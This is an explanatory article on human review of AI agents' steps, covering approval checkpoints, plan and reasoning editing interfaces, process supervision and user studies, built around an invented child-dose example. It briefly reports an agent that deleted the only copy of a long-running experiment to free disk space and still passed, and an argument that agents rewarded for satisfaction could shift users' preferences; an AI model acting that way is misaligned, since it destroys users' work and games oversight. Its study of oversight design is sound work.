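# Human review of AI agents' reasoning steps: approval interfaces, team performance and the datasets that result

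## Agents, reasoning steps and the reasons for checking them

In human review of an AI agent's steps, a person judges the agent's work step by step rather than only the finished result. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code runner or a database. Some agents stop during a task so that a person can approve, correct or reject a step before the work continues. In other cases, the person reads the record of the steps after the task has ended.

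*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced a common design for agents. The model writes a thought, which is a piece of reasoning in ordinary language, then issues an action, such as a search, and the tool returns an observation. All three enter the context, the running text that the model reads before writing more. A thought can affect the outside world only by influencing what the model writes next.

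A step is one unit of an agent's work that a person can judge by itself: a line of reasoning, a tool call or an item of a plan. Researchers define steps differently. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) groups one thought, one action and one observation into a step, but judges only the thought and the action because the observation comes from the environment. Work on mathematical reasoning usually treats each line of a written solution as a step. The trace, which many papers call a trajectory, is the record of an agent's steps and the tool results it received.

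A plan is the list of intended steps that an agent writes before it acts. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates planning, or deciding what steps to take and in what order, from execution, or carrying them out. An agent can fail at either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studies Magentic-UI, a browser-operating agent that lets the user intervene in both. The user can edit the plan before it runs and take over the browser at any time, and must approve irreversible actions. A checkpoint is a point at which an agent stops and waits for a person, and a verdict is the person's decision there.

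### An invented example

Later sections return to the following invented case. An agent must work out a drug dose for a child who weighs 44 lb, at 15 mg per kilogram of body weight. One kilogram is about 2.2 lb, so the child weighs 20 kg.

| Step | What the agent does | Agent's result | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the child's weight | 44 lb | 44 lb |
| 2 | Records the weight in kilograms | 44 kg | 20 kg |
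| 3 | Finds the dose rule | 15 mg per kg | 15 mg per kg |
| 4 | Multiplies weight by dose | 660 mg | 300 mg |
| 5 | Drafts the order | 660 mg | 300 mg |

The agent makes only one new mistake, at step 2. The dose rule at step 3 is right, and the multiplication at step 4 is correct but uses a wrong number. The order at step 5 is more than twice the correct dose, but it looks like any other order. It doesn't mention pounds, and no tool has returned an error message.

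### How an early error spreads

The simplest account of failure on long tasks treats each step as an independent trial. Sinha and colleagues explain that if an agent gets each step right with probability p and never repairs a mistake, it completes t steps without error with probability pᵗ. The number of steps it can complete at a success rate s is therefore ln(s)/ln(p). An agent that is right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, while one that is right 99.9% of the time has an even chance of completing about 693. This is the basic case for review, because a person who caught and repaired nine out of ten wrong steps, and spoiled no good ones, would raise the first agent's accuracy from 99% to 99.9% and so extend its run from about 69 steps to about 693.

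Neither assumption holds for real agents, which sometimes repair their mistakes and whose steps are not independent. Sinha and colleagues tested independence by giving models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word and asking them to keep a running total as new words arrived. When the researchers planted wrong totals in earlier turns, the models made more new mistakes later. "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, were largely unaffected.

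That progress would not by itself prevent the error in the dose example. Sinha and colleagues count an update as correct if it follows properly from the previous state, even if that state was wrong, so step 4 counts as correct. A more reliable model would be more likely to multiply 44 by 15 correctly, but it would still arrive at 660 mg unless it went back to step 1 and noticed the unit.

Inherited error of this sort is common in practice. Rahman and colleagues collected 2,518 agent runs on programming, computer-use and bioinformatics tasks, and two people independently located the first mistake in each. After a first mistake the agent went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never detected the error at all. On the tasks with a label for every step, a step was roughly 11 to 14 times likelier to be wrong when the step before it was wrong than when it was right. Invalid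 actions were the most common mistakes, but mostly as after-effects; the mistakes that started a failure were more often errors of reasoning and planning. (A language model, not a person, sorted the mistakes into these types.)

Whether an agent recovered depended a good deal on feedback. Programming agents often overlooked their own mistakes but recovered because the environment exposed them. Computer-use agents noticed more of their mistakes but stayed stuck. The dose calculation provides no such feedback, because the multiplication runs without an error whether the weight is in pounds or kilograms.

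A reviewer who waits for something to look wrong will often step in too late. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents built on models from 2025. In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7. The median point after which the agent did not recover was around step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble came around step 16. The researchers set these points in hindsight, so the step 12 figure shows only that the agents did not recover, and a person who stepped in at step 13 might have saved some of the runs.

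The evidence against an error may be in the trace long before that. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, an observation or message contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The "44 lb" at step 1 is evidence of this kind. These figures deserve some caution because a language model did the annotation. The only check against human annotators that the paper reports is on runs that already had labels, where the model placed the start of the failure within one step of the human choice 59% of the time.

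Another model, instead of a person, could search for errors. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models on finding the first mistake in a run, and the best succeeded in 26.8% of software-engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. A far smaller model did better after the researchers trained it on labelled steps. This suggests that human verdicts could be useful beyond the task being reviewed, as data for training models to find errors.

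### Two purposes of review

A reviewer's verdict can stop an error in the current task. If the reviewer changes 44 kg to 20 kg at step 2, the agent never drafts the 660 mg order. The verdict can also serve as a step label, a recorded judgement that a step is right, wrong or neutral, which developers can use to train later models.

Protecting the child and producing training data require different things from a reviewer. To protect the child, the reviewer only has to act before the order takes effect, and rejecting step 5 is enough. That rejection is poor training data because it blames a step that merely copied a number. A useful label has to identify step 2, but it can be added a week later. Live review also requires a person's attention each time the agent stops for approval, which creates the problem of approval fatigue.

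Both purposes are older than language-model agents. Robotics researchers had long trained machines to copy an expert's actions, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) addressed a weakness in this method. A learner that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps, because a single mistake may lead it into situations the expert never demonstrated. If ε is 0.001 and T is 100, that is up to 10 mistakes, whereas adding up the error probability for each step would give 0.1.

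Their remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in the states the learner reached, and retrains the learner with those answers added to its training data. Under the paper's assumptions, the expected loss from the learner's mistakes then grows in proportion to T, the number of steps in the task, provided that the expert could recover from those mistakes with limited further loss. Likewise, labels for agents are most useful on the steps that the agent itself takes, including its bad ones.

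DAgger can require a person to give the right action while the machine does something else, which is awkward for a human driver. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the driver decide when to step in. The driver watched the learner steer, took the wheel when the car entered an unsafe state, and handed control back once it was safe. Only the driver's recovery actions went into the training data. In simulation, the resulting policies left the road and collided less often than those from DAgger or plain copying. The method needs a person who can recognise danger quickly, and Kelly and colleagues rule it out for settings where nobody can.

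*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment closer to a present-day approval interface. A person watched a game-playing program for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down, and blocked any move that would cause a catastrophe as the researchers had defined it. The system labeled each proposed move as blocked or allowed and stored it, and the researchers used these labels to train an automatic "Blocker" to take over from the person. In Pong and Space Invaders, no catastrophes occurred. In Road Runner, where the dangers were more varied, the catastrophe rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. The researchers concluded that the scheme as built would not scale, because other games would have required a person to watch for years.

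This line of work continues in robotics. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, covers DAgger, human takeover, and methods in which the robot asks for help when a situation looks new or risky.

With language-model agents, a person can also correct the written reasoning. Yao and colleagues showed this in a text game set in a simulated household, where an agent had failed a task after writing a thought that contained a false sentence. When a person deleted that sentence and added some hints to a later thought, the agent completed the task. These two edits replaced what might have been tens of typed actions. They worked because the agent reads its earlier thoughts as part of the context, so changing one can alter everything that follows. Yao and colleagues gave only this one example and left systematic study to later work.

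### Supervising the process or the outcome

A model can be trained with feedback on its final result alone, which is called outcome supervision, or on each step of its work, which is called process supervision. The same division applies to reward models, which score another model's work. An outcome reward model is trained to score a whole solution by whether its final answer is right, while a process reward model is trained on step labels to score each step.

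In the dose example, outcome supervision shows only that 660 mg is wrong, while process supervision also shows that the error entered at step 2. The difference is greater when faulty steps lead to the right answer. Suppose the agent had also divided by 2.2 at step 4, without giving a reason. The order would read 300 mg and pass an outcome check, but the record would still give the child's weight as 44 kg, which could make the next prescription wrong.

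*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task, using grade-school word problems. It reports the rate of wrong final answers and, separately, "trace error", the share of correct-answer solutions that contained at least one wrong step. A model that learned from final answers alone got 16.6% of answers wrong, and one that learned to imitate worked solutions got 14.8% wrong, both with an outcome reward model helping to pick the answer. Their trace error differed much more, at 12.4% and 4.4% respectively. In one case, the answer-trained model reached the correct answer of 12 face masks after stating that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day".

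The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The raters often disagreed, and the 12.4% could be anywhere from 2.1% to 22.8%, depending on whether both raters or only one had to mark a step as wrong. Surprisingly, the outcome reward model's scores agreed more often with human step labels (85%) than with the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). When the researchers used such a model to guide the answer-trained system, the system's trace error fell to 5.5%. They suspected that this was specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

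On harder problems, process supervision also improved the answers themselves. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used a process reward model to choose among many candidate solutions to problems from MATH, a more difficult test set. The chosen solutions were right 78.2% of the time, well above what an outcome reward model achieved. The process reward model was trained on PRM800K, a collection of 800,000 human step labels. Because the two reward models had learned from different data, the researchers repeated the comparison at smaller scale on identical solutions, using the large process reward model instead of humans to label them, and process supervision again produced better results. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers have since turned increasingly to automatic labelling and have extended the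 method from mathematics to code, robotics and agents.

As a rule of thumb, Uesato and colleagues suggest outcome feedback for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success and process feedback for the rest. Many agent tasks fall into the second group, because an agent can do damage while producing a good result. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space, deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to make room, and still received a passing score.

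Another argument comes from AI safety. An agent rewarded for users' overall satisfaction can gain by shifting what users want towards things that are easier to supply. Uesato and colleagues argue that if people instead judge each action on its merits, later changes in users' preferences bring that action no extra reward. They present this as a motivation that experiments had yet to test.

Process supervision requires the reviewer to understand the work. One can optimise a computer chip's layout for power and area without knowing why a given layout is good, but judging each design move takes an expert. A written step also may not reflect the computation inside the model that produced it, as Uesato and colleagues caution about all verbal reasoning. This matters less at step 2 of the dose calculation, because the agent multiplies the number it wrote there.

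## What the reviewer sees and can do

A reviewer can catch the wrong weight at step 2 of the dose example only if the agent stops there and the screen shows enough to reveal the mistake. Developers have built such stops at three levels: the plan before work begins, the individual actions, and the written reasoning behind them. How an agent stops and restarts is easiest to follow for a single action.

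### One checkpoint from start to finish

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, documents a typical version of this mechanism. Suppose the dose agent uses a tool named "record weight" to write to the patient's record. At step 2, the model writes a request to run that tool with the value 44 and the unit kg. LangChain's review software inspects the request before the tool runs.

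A rule then determines whether the agent stops for review. The developer lists the tools that need review and the decisions a reviewer may make about each; every other tool runs without review. The developer can also set a condition on the details of the request, such as stopping only when the new weight differs from the last recorded one by more than 10%. The agent therefore stops only where the developer foresaw a need for review. If the list contains only the tool that drafts orders, the agent first stops at step 5, where the reviewer sees 660 mg, while the weight in pounds appeared four steps earlier.

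The software checks such a condition again when the run resumes. If the check now finds that no review is necessary, the software runs the tool and ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection. For example, if a rule requires review only outside office hours, the software could ignore a rejection that someone enters at nine in the morning. LangChain tells developers to write conditions that always give the same result for the same request.

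If the rule requires a stop, the software saves the state of the run, so the pause can last as long as the reviewer needs. LangChain explains that the reviewer can refresh the page or answer from a different screen, and the agent continues from where it stopped instead of replaying the whole run.

The reviewer next sees a card describing the request. LangChain advises developers to show what the agent wants to do and why, with the full details of the call. For step 2, a card that followed this advice might read "Record weight: 44 kg. Needed to calculate the dose." This would look correct because many children weigh 44 kg, and only a reviewer who remembered the "44 lb" from step 1 would object.

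So a card may need to show more than the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes four approval screens that differ in how much background they give. The barest omits the details of the call, and a second includes them. A third adds the relevant policy and a chronological log of earlier events. The fourth contains the same facts as the third, but links the earlier events to the pending action and shows their combined effect. In the dose example, the chronological log would have "44 lb" somewhere above the request, while a linked display could put the two weights side by side.

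The reviewer now enters a verdict. LangChain offers four decisions, of which "edit" is its name for correcting a step.

| Decision | What the reviewer enters at step 2 | What the software does | What the agent reads next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Nothing more | Runs the tool with 44 kg | The tool's result for 44 kg |
| Edit | 20 in place of 44 | Runs the tool with 20 kg | The tool's result for 20 kg |
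| Reject | "The 44 is in pounds. Convert it first." | Does not run the tool | The reviewer's message |
| Respond | "20 kg", in answer to the agent's question | Does not run the tool | "20 kg", as the tool's result |

"Respond" fits a different version of step 2, in which the agent calls a tool that only asks a person for the child's weight in kilograms. It is the wrong way to refuse a request because the software passes the reviewer's message to the model as a successful tool result. If a reviewer answered "record weight" with "this looks wrong", the record would stay empty, but the agent might continue as though it had saved the weight.

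If the reviewer rejects a call without giving a reason, the software supplies a standard message that the tool did not run and that the model should not retry the same call unless the user asks. The dose agent would then be told not to record 44 kg, but not that the 44 is in pounds. LangChain recommends keeping edits small, because a large change may lead the model to change its approach and run the tool more than once.

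An agent can also request several actions at once. By default, the software collects them into one list and requires the decisions in the same order, so an interface that mixed up the order could attach a rejection to the wrong action. A newer setting, which LangChain recommends for new agents, gives each request its own identifier. With this setting, if a reviewer sends several decisions together and one is invalid, the tools for the other requests may run while the screen still lists those requests as waiting. Answering them again runs the tools twice, which would matter for drug orders.

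The run resumes once the reviewer gives a verdict. LangChain advises developers to log every decision with its time and the reviewer's identity. Developers would also need this log to turn verdicts into training data. LangChain also recommends making approval a single click and using longer procedures only for edits and rejections. That saves time when most requests are right, but at step 2 approval is the wrong verdict, and this design makes it the easiest one to give.

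### Reviewing the plan

A plan for the dose task might read: record the weight in kilograms, find the dose rule, multiply, draft the order. A reviewer who knew that the clinic's scales read in pounds could add a conversion step before the agent started. But if the plan already included the conversion and the agent skipped it, the reviewer could not find the error by reading the plan.

Magentic-UI, Microsoft's browser-operating agent, shows the user its plan before it starts work (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic-UI*). If the request is unclear, the lead agent first asks a question. It then displays the plan as a list of ordinary sentences, which the user can edit directly or ask the agent to change. The agent doesn't start until the user accepts the plan. The developers chose sentences over program code, which would have allowed more complex plans, because users can understand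 sentences more easily. They also expect users to contribute what they know about how to do the task. For example, an agent asked to buy a laptop charger might plan to search Amazon, and a user who knows that only the manufacturer sells it can change that line.

During the run, the screen shows the agent's browser next to an account of its actions. The user can pause the agent, take over the browser and then hand control back. Microsoft calls the approval requests for irreversible actions, such as confirming a booking, "action guards". When the agent finishes a step of the plan, the interface collapses the actions under it to keep the display manageable, though the user can reopen them. In the dose task, collapsing them could hide the 44 lb reading just as it became relevant.

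The agent can also ask for help, but it is instructed to do so only after other attempts have failed. Mozannar and colleagues based this rule on informal use and note that they had no data on when best to interrupt someone. The rule would not help at step 2, where nothing fails. Their evaluation used benchmark tasks, simulated users, qualitative sessions with real users and security tests. The later comparison of people and agents working together covers the task scores.

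Cocoa, a document editor for scientists, lets a researcher divide work with an agent (Feng, Pu and colleagues, *Cocoa*, 2024). The researcher highlights a question in a project document and chooses among several plans from the agent. Each step has a switch that assigns it to the agent or to the researcher. The researcher can rewrite, add or delete steps, run them one at a time or all together, and edit each step's output, for instance by removing irrelevant papers from a search. The run pauses when it reaches a step assigned to the researcher. In the dose task, a nurse could keep the conversion to kilograms for herself and leave the rest to the agent.

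In late 2024, sixteen researchers each worked on two questions from their own projects, one with Cocoa and one with an ordinary chat window connected to the same agent. Both systems used GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed. Participants gave Cocoa a median rating of 4 out of 5 for how easily they could steer it, and gave chat a 3. Ratings for ease of use and for the usefulness of the results did not differ significantly. With Cocoa, participants spent 34% of the session passively inspecting output, compared with 54% with chat, and spent more of the session changing what the agent had produced.

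Participants completed 86 steps in Cocoa, of which they edited 28 and reassigned 15. They deleted about 16% of the items that the agent's steps returned, which Feng and colleagues take as a sign of reasonable precision. That rate could equally mean that participants missed poor items, since nobody judged the items independently.

In the lab, participants rarely used the switch that assigns a step to the person or the agent. Most gave every step to the agent, some out of curiosity and one for lack of time. Seven of the participants then used Cocoa for a week on their own research and kept more steps for themselves, typically deep reading, experiments and decisions about the central idea. One often kept the last step because it concerned the project's new contribution, and they did not trust the agent with that. A 90-minute session can therefore give a wrong picture of how people will divide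 work with an agent once they know it.

Magentic-UI and Cocoa both present a plan as a list. AMBIPOM draws it as a graph, in which each box is a task for a specialised agent and each arrow carries a result from one box to the next. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, give the user several ways to change it:

- edit the graph by hand, adding, deleting or rewriting boxes and arrows;
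- merge several boxes into one or split one in two, by hand or with the model's help;
- write feedback on the whole plan, which the model then regenerates;
- select part of the plan and write feedback on that part only.

Drawing the connections makes mismatched inputs and outputs easier to see. If one box in the dose plan produced "weight in pounds" and the next expected "weight in kilograms", the mismatch would show on the arrow between them. When He and colleagues had three models write 200 plans each, the faults were mostly wrong connections and mismatched inputs and outputs. Faults were rarer with newer models. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the software could not read, while GPT-5-mini produced 5 faulty plans. A reviewer therefore has much less to find in a recent model's plans for short tasks like these.

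He and colleagues tested the editing tools with 13 people from one industrial research lab. Each person repaired possibly flawed plans for eight questions, four with the full set of tools and four with only hand edits and feedback on the whole plan. The researchers expected the full set to produce better plans, but participants reached the right answer in 37 of 52 tasks (71.2%) with the basic tools and 33 of 52 (63.5%) with the full set. The gap is too small to show that the extra tools did harm. Participants reported less mental effort when editing the graph with the full set (3.9 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale).

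Participants' comments help explain which tools they chose. Editing by hand was laborious but predictable, while one person compared regenerating the whole plan to "rolling a dice". The model-assisted merge and split tools fell between the two, and participants rated them the easiest to use. Participants checked less as the sessions went on. Early on they recalculated numbers and inspected intermediate results, but later, tired and hurrying to finish, they often accepted answers that merely looked plausible. He and colleagues also report that trust rose from 3.6 to 5.5 out of 7, but the first figure is for trust in the accuracy of language models in general and the second is for trust in the merge and split tools, so they do not measure a change in the same attitude.

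*PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) deals with plans that go wrong after work has started. The system, Plover, operates ordinary desktop software by looking at screenshots and moving the mouse, and it displays its plan throughout. The user can edit the remaining steps, explain the problem in words or mark the spot on a screenshot. Marking helps when a screen has many similar fields and "the second box" could mean several things. The planner then proposes changes to the remaining steps and leaves the completed ones in place. If the software detects that the agent is making no progress, it proposes a recovery step itself and displays it.

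Six people tried an early prototype that contained a deliberate error. All six found that they could point out a location more precisely by marking the screenshot than with words alone, but several were unsure how their marks would affect the plan. Venkatesan and colleagues then ran the finished system on 38 difficult tasks without help, and 26 did not succeed. With expert guidance, averaging about two interventions per task, 17 of those 26 succeeded fully and 6 partly.

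These repairs show that many failed runs were recoverable, though agents often fail to recover alone. They are weak evidence of how well a reviewer would do in normal use, because the experts worked only on tasks that had already failed. An ordinary user must also decide whether anything is wrong, and might disrupt a run that was going well. Some of the 26 tasks might also have succeeded on a second attempt without help.

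### Reviewing actions

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) built Pista, an agent that works inside Microsoft Excel, because spreadsheets display values and hide the formulas that produced them (*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*). Unlike LangChain's review software, Pista stops after making a change instead of before. This is practical in a spreadsheet because the user can go back to an earlier version, but it wouldn't work for an email or a payment.

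Eight people tried an earlier version of Pista, which highlighted every changed cell and stopped at every small operation. They found the highlighting overwhelming and disliked the frequent stops. Pista now groups small operations and stops when the agent changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each stop, it explains what the agent did and why, and shows the formula, the cells the formula reads and the cells it fills. Checking the formula is quicker than checking the cells, since one formula may fill 500 of them.

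In the dose example, if the weight column held pounds, this display would show the reviewer a formula that multiplied the weight by 15 without dividing by 2.2. The reviewer could ask a question about the step or type a correction that applied only to that step. If later steps depended on the correction, Pista would create a new branch and keep the original so the reviewer could compare the two.

Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, used Pista for one financial task and a simpler version for another. The simpler version made all its changes at once and then summarised them. Participants completed practically the same share of subtasks with Pista (53%) as with the simpler version (50%). They noticed slightly more problems per session with Pista (2.12 against 1.75), but these counts include problems that the tool pointed out.

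The clearer differences were in understanding and effort. After each task, participants explained what the agent had done and why, and the researchers counted the procedures, formulas and specific details they mentioned. Participants mentioned an average of 4.4 with Pista and 2.9 without it. Their corrections were also shorter with Pista, about 13 words instead of 28, because they did not have to restate the whole task. They sent fewer prompts too, but the size of the difference is unclear because the paper gives Pista's average as 3.18 in one place and 2.19 in another, against 4.00 for the simpler agent.

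Twelve of the 16 said that Pista gave them a stronger sense of owning the result. Sabouri and colleagues conclude that taking part during the work lets people catch errors they would miss in a finished spreadsheet. Some participants described such cases, but the nearly equal completion rates show that catching any extra errors did little to improve the final product. One participant trusted Pista enough to feel less need for thorough checking and considered this an advantage, which it would be only if the agent deserved the trust.

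### Reviewing written reasoning

Models that reason before answering may write several pages of reasoning, which few people read. In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) designed Hippo, an interface that arranges this text as a tree, with general topics at the top and details below, to make it easier to inspect. Of the 16 people who tested Hippo, 11 had rarely or never looked at a model's reasoning before.

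Hippo uses GPT-4o to divide DeepSeek-R1's reasoning into a tree of topics and mark the places where the user's knowledge would help. The tree grows on the screen as the user reads and pauses at the marked places for input, which the user can skip. The user can also edit, delete, add or regenerate any part. Hippo then returns the revised reasoning to DeepSeek-R1, which writes a new answer from it. The first prototype paused at every part of the tree, but this demanded too much attention, so the developers limited the pauses to the marked places.

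In the dose example, one branch of the tree might contain the sentence "The child weighs 44, so I will record 44 kg." If GPT-4o marked this as an assumption, Hippo would stop and ask about the unit. Otherwise, the user would have to notice the problem while reading. What the reviewer sees therefore depends on what a second model flags.

Hippo also highlights the parts of the reasoning that correspond to each sentence of the answer. GPT-4o matches them by comparing the meanings of the two texts, so a highlight shows that a sentence and a piece of reasoning are related, but not that DeepSeek-R1 used that reasoning to produce the sentence.

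In the test, each participant considered two everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take over the finances of parents whose memory is failing. They used Hippo for one dilemma and had the same kind of reasoning as plain, editable text for the other. On seven-point scales, participants rated their control at 5.8 with Hippo and 4.2 with plain text, and their awareness of the model's assumptions at 6.3 and 4.7. They also felt more confident about their decision with Hippo. They were slightly more satisfied with its answer, but that difference was not significant.

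Participants could edit the reasoning, but they seldom changed the tree unless Hippo prompted them with a question. With the plain text, one participant said they did not know where to start. After using Hippo, seven participants were more careful with the final answer, seven were less careful, and two reported no difference. One of those who became less careful trusted the answer to reflect the feedback already given. The study could not show which group judged better, because the dilemmas had no correct answers.

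### Why ratings do not measure accuracy

Measuring a reviewer's accuracy takes two figures, the share of wrong steps the reviewer stops (the catch rate) and the rate at which the reviewer rejects right ones. Both require someone to establish beforehand which steps are wrong. The user studies of Cocoa, AMBIPOM, Pista and Hippo report neither figure. The AMBIPOM study came closest, since its plans could contain errors known to the researchers. But the researchers graded the final answers, not the errors participants found, and an answer could be wrong because of a poor web search even if the participant had repaired the plan.

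Ratings cannot fill this gap because they can improve while performance stays the same. People using AMBIPOM's full set of tools reported less effort but gave no more correct answers. A feeling of control can even be harmful if it leads people to accept work they would otherwise have checked. In the dose example, a reviewer who has followed and approved every step may be more confident in 660 mg than someone who sees only the finished order and recalculates the dose.

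Small samples also make modest effects hard to detect. Scores in the Pista study varied widely between participants (the standard deviation was 0.31 with Pista and 0.40 without). Treating the two sets of scores as independent gives the 3-point difference in completed subtasks a margin of error of about 25 points either way. A study of 16 people might well have produced the same result whether Pista raised the completion rate by 25 points or lowered it by 20. Comparing each participant's own scores with and without Pista could narrow that range, but the published averages do not show by how much. Pang and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which is large by the usual convention, so they could easily have missed a smaller improvement in satisfaction.

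The participants also differed from many people who will review agents at work. Most were researchers, students or frequent users of language models, and they tried a new interface for an hour or two while someone observed them. A nurse who approves orders throughout a shift has less time and more at stake, but also knows what a normal dose is.

A direct test would give such nurses a set of dose traces, some wrongly recording 44 kg and others correctly recording 20 kg, and vary only the screen. The researchers would count how many wrong weights the nurses stopped and how many right ones they let through. The second count is essential because a screen that alarmed nurses into rejecting every trace would stop all the wrong weights but also keep every child from getting a dose.

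## How a correction changes what the agent does next

If the nurse in the dose example catches the incorrect 44 kg at step 2 before the agent goes on, the agent continues with the corrected weight and has nothing to redo. If she notices it after step 5, while the order is still a draft, the agent must redo the multiplication and the order because both use the weight. It can keep the dose rule from step 3, which is the same for a child of any weight.

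If the agent has already written 44 kg to the patient's record, the record stays wrong until another tool call replaces the value, even if the trace has been corrected.

### Four routes back into the agent

| Route | What the model reads next | What the agent redoes |
|---|---|---|
| Comment in the chat | The whole old trace, then "the 44 is in pounds" | Steps 2, 4 and 5, if it applies the comment fully |
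| Fresh attempt | The original request | All five steps |
| Edit of the trace | Steps 1 and 2, with 20 kg in place of 44 kg | Steps 3, 4 and 5 |
| Change to the plan | The new plan and the results that still hold | The conversion and steps 4 and 5 |

The model has to work out which steps a comment affects, while "44 kg" and "660 mg" stay in the context. *Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common failure in which the model agrees that it made a mistake and then repeats it. Comments about how to reason, such as "convert to kilograms before you multiply", can be especially unreliable. According to *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026), open reasoning models followed such instructions in fewer than 25% of traces on one benchmark. A rejection with a message, as in LangChain's software, also counts as a comment here.

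A fresh attempt removes the wrong number from the context but doesn't stop the agent from making the same mistake again. If the agent confuses the units in three attempts out of ten, and the attempts are independent, the second try has a 30% chance of repeating the error. The reviewer also has to recheck steps 1 and 3, although they were right the first time. Adding "the clinic's scales read in pounds" to the request would help, but the reviewer would then be supplying information as well as restarting the agent.

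To make an edit, the reviewer changes 44 to 20 in the trace itself. The software deletes everything after that point, and the model continues as if it had written 20 kg. The deletion prevents the trace from containing both a weight of 20 kg and a dose of 660 mg, but it also makes the agent repeat one lookup of the dose rule unnecessarily.

A change to the plan can avoid that lookup if the software has a record of which steps depend on which. The reviewer adds "convert pounds to kilograms", and the software reruns only the steps that use the result, much as a spreadsheet recalculates. *Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to written reasoning. It draws the reasoning as a graph, and "pruning" a step deletes it along with everything that follows from it. For ordinary reasoning, it draws an arrow from each step to the next, so pruning step 2 would delete the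 dose rule too. An unnecessary arrow wastes a little work, but a missing one is more dangerous. Step 5 uses the result of step 4, and without an arrow between them the software could leave 660 mg in the order.

### Editing compared with starting over

Vis-CoT also lets the user "graft" a new step onto the graph. The software then sends the model the valid steps up to that point, followed by the user's step, and prompts it to continue. Pather and colleagues tested this with 24 people from a university, some using Vis-CoT and others in comparison groups. In the main comparison group, people could read the model's reasoning but could only accept the answer or regenerate the whole solution.

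With Vis-CoT, accuracy was 91.7% instead of 74.8% on grade-school word problems, and 94.1% instead of 79.5% on yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. The largest difference, 24 points, was on 100 planning tasks that the researchers wrote themselves (92% against 68%). Users made about two interventions per task. They finished in 285 seconds on average, against 411 for the comparison group, because that group spent time on regeneration. In one session the model correctly counted 98 legs on a farm's animals and then added two for the farmer. The user pruned that step, which left the correct total.

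These gains combine the effects of two abilities that the comparison group lacked. Vis-CoT users could contribute their own knowledge, even by writing the step that settles the answer, and they could keep the model's good steps when they did so. The study had no group that corrected the model by chat, and it used Llama-2-70B, a model from 2023. A current model would make far fewer mistakes on grade-school problems, so human review would improve its results less.

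### Editing compared with chat

Zhou and colleagues compared chat with a system in which the user edits the model's reasoning like a document. The software compares the old and new versions, highlights the edited part, trims filler from the text before it and removes most of the text after it. It also masks numbers outside the edit. A second model can condense the result before it goes back to the first model with the original question. The first model then starts a new answer from this rewritten prompt instead of continuing its old trace. The researchers chose this design because a prompt too similar to the old one often led the model to repeat its mistakes.

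The tests used several sets of questions, including 20,000 difficult science and mathematics problems. The model solved 54.2% of these at the first attempt. After one round of correction, it had solved 65.2% with chat and 74.9% with editing, so chat fixed about 24% of the wrong answers and editing about 45%. After four rounds the gap was smaller, with 80.4% solved using chat and 86.7% using editing.

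Zhou and colleagues report an improvement of over 25% in correction success over the chat version. This is an average relative gain, not 25 percentage points, and it varied by model. With GPT-4o, the share of corrections that took effect rose from 67.4% to 78.9%, a relative gain of 17%. The researchers also report using about 40% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Part of this saving arose because the chat version sent its full, uncompressed history each time.

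Simulated reviewers made most of the corrections. A program called QAgent used a language model to compare each answer with a reference solution and write feedback. Within four rounds of feedback, students guided the tested model to the right answer on 172 of 200 hard problems it had previously failed, and QAgent did so on 150. The simulation therefore did not exaggerate what capable people could achieve on those problems. But QAgent had access to the reference solution, so the large tests measure how well a model uses a good correction, not how often a reviewer would produce one.

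Editing may explain only part of the gain. Correction success fell by 11% when the researchers replaced editing with three rounds of chat history, and by 23% when they kept editing but left out the trimming and masking. The advantage over methods other than plain chat was slight. After five rounds, Deep Interaction reached 96.8%, compared with 96.1% for a method that takes guidance step by step.

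*CO-FACTCHECKER* (Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) combines comments and edits for checking factual claims. The reviewer writes comments in ordinary language, and a small "editor" model turns each one into a change to the trace, which can be removing a step, modifying a step or adding guidance at the end. The main model then continues from the edited trace. In the dose example, the reviewer would write "the 44 is in pounds", and the editor would have to change step 2 and remove the 660 mg.

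Sahnan and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for editing. A chat can only add text, so the wrong step stays in the context. Let L* be the lowest expected loss the model can reach once the wrong step is gone. If the step keeps some influence for as long as it remains, the expected loss is at least L* + β for some β > 0, however many comments are added. An edit that deletes the step can reach L*.

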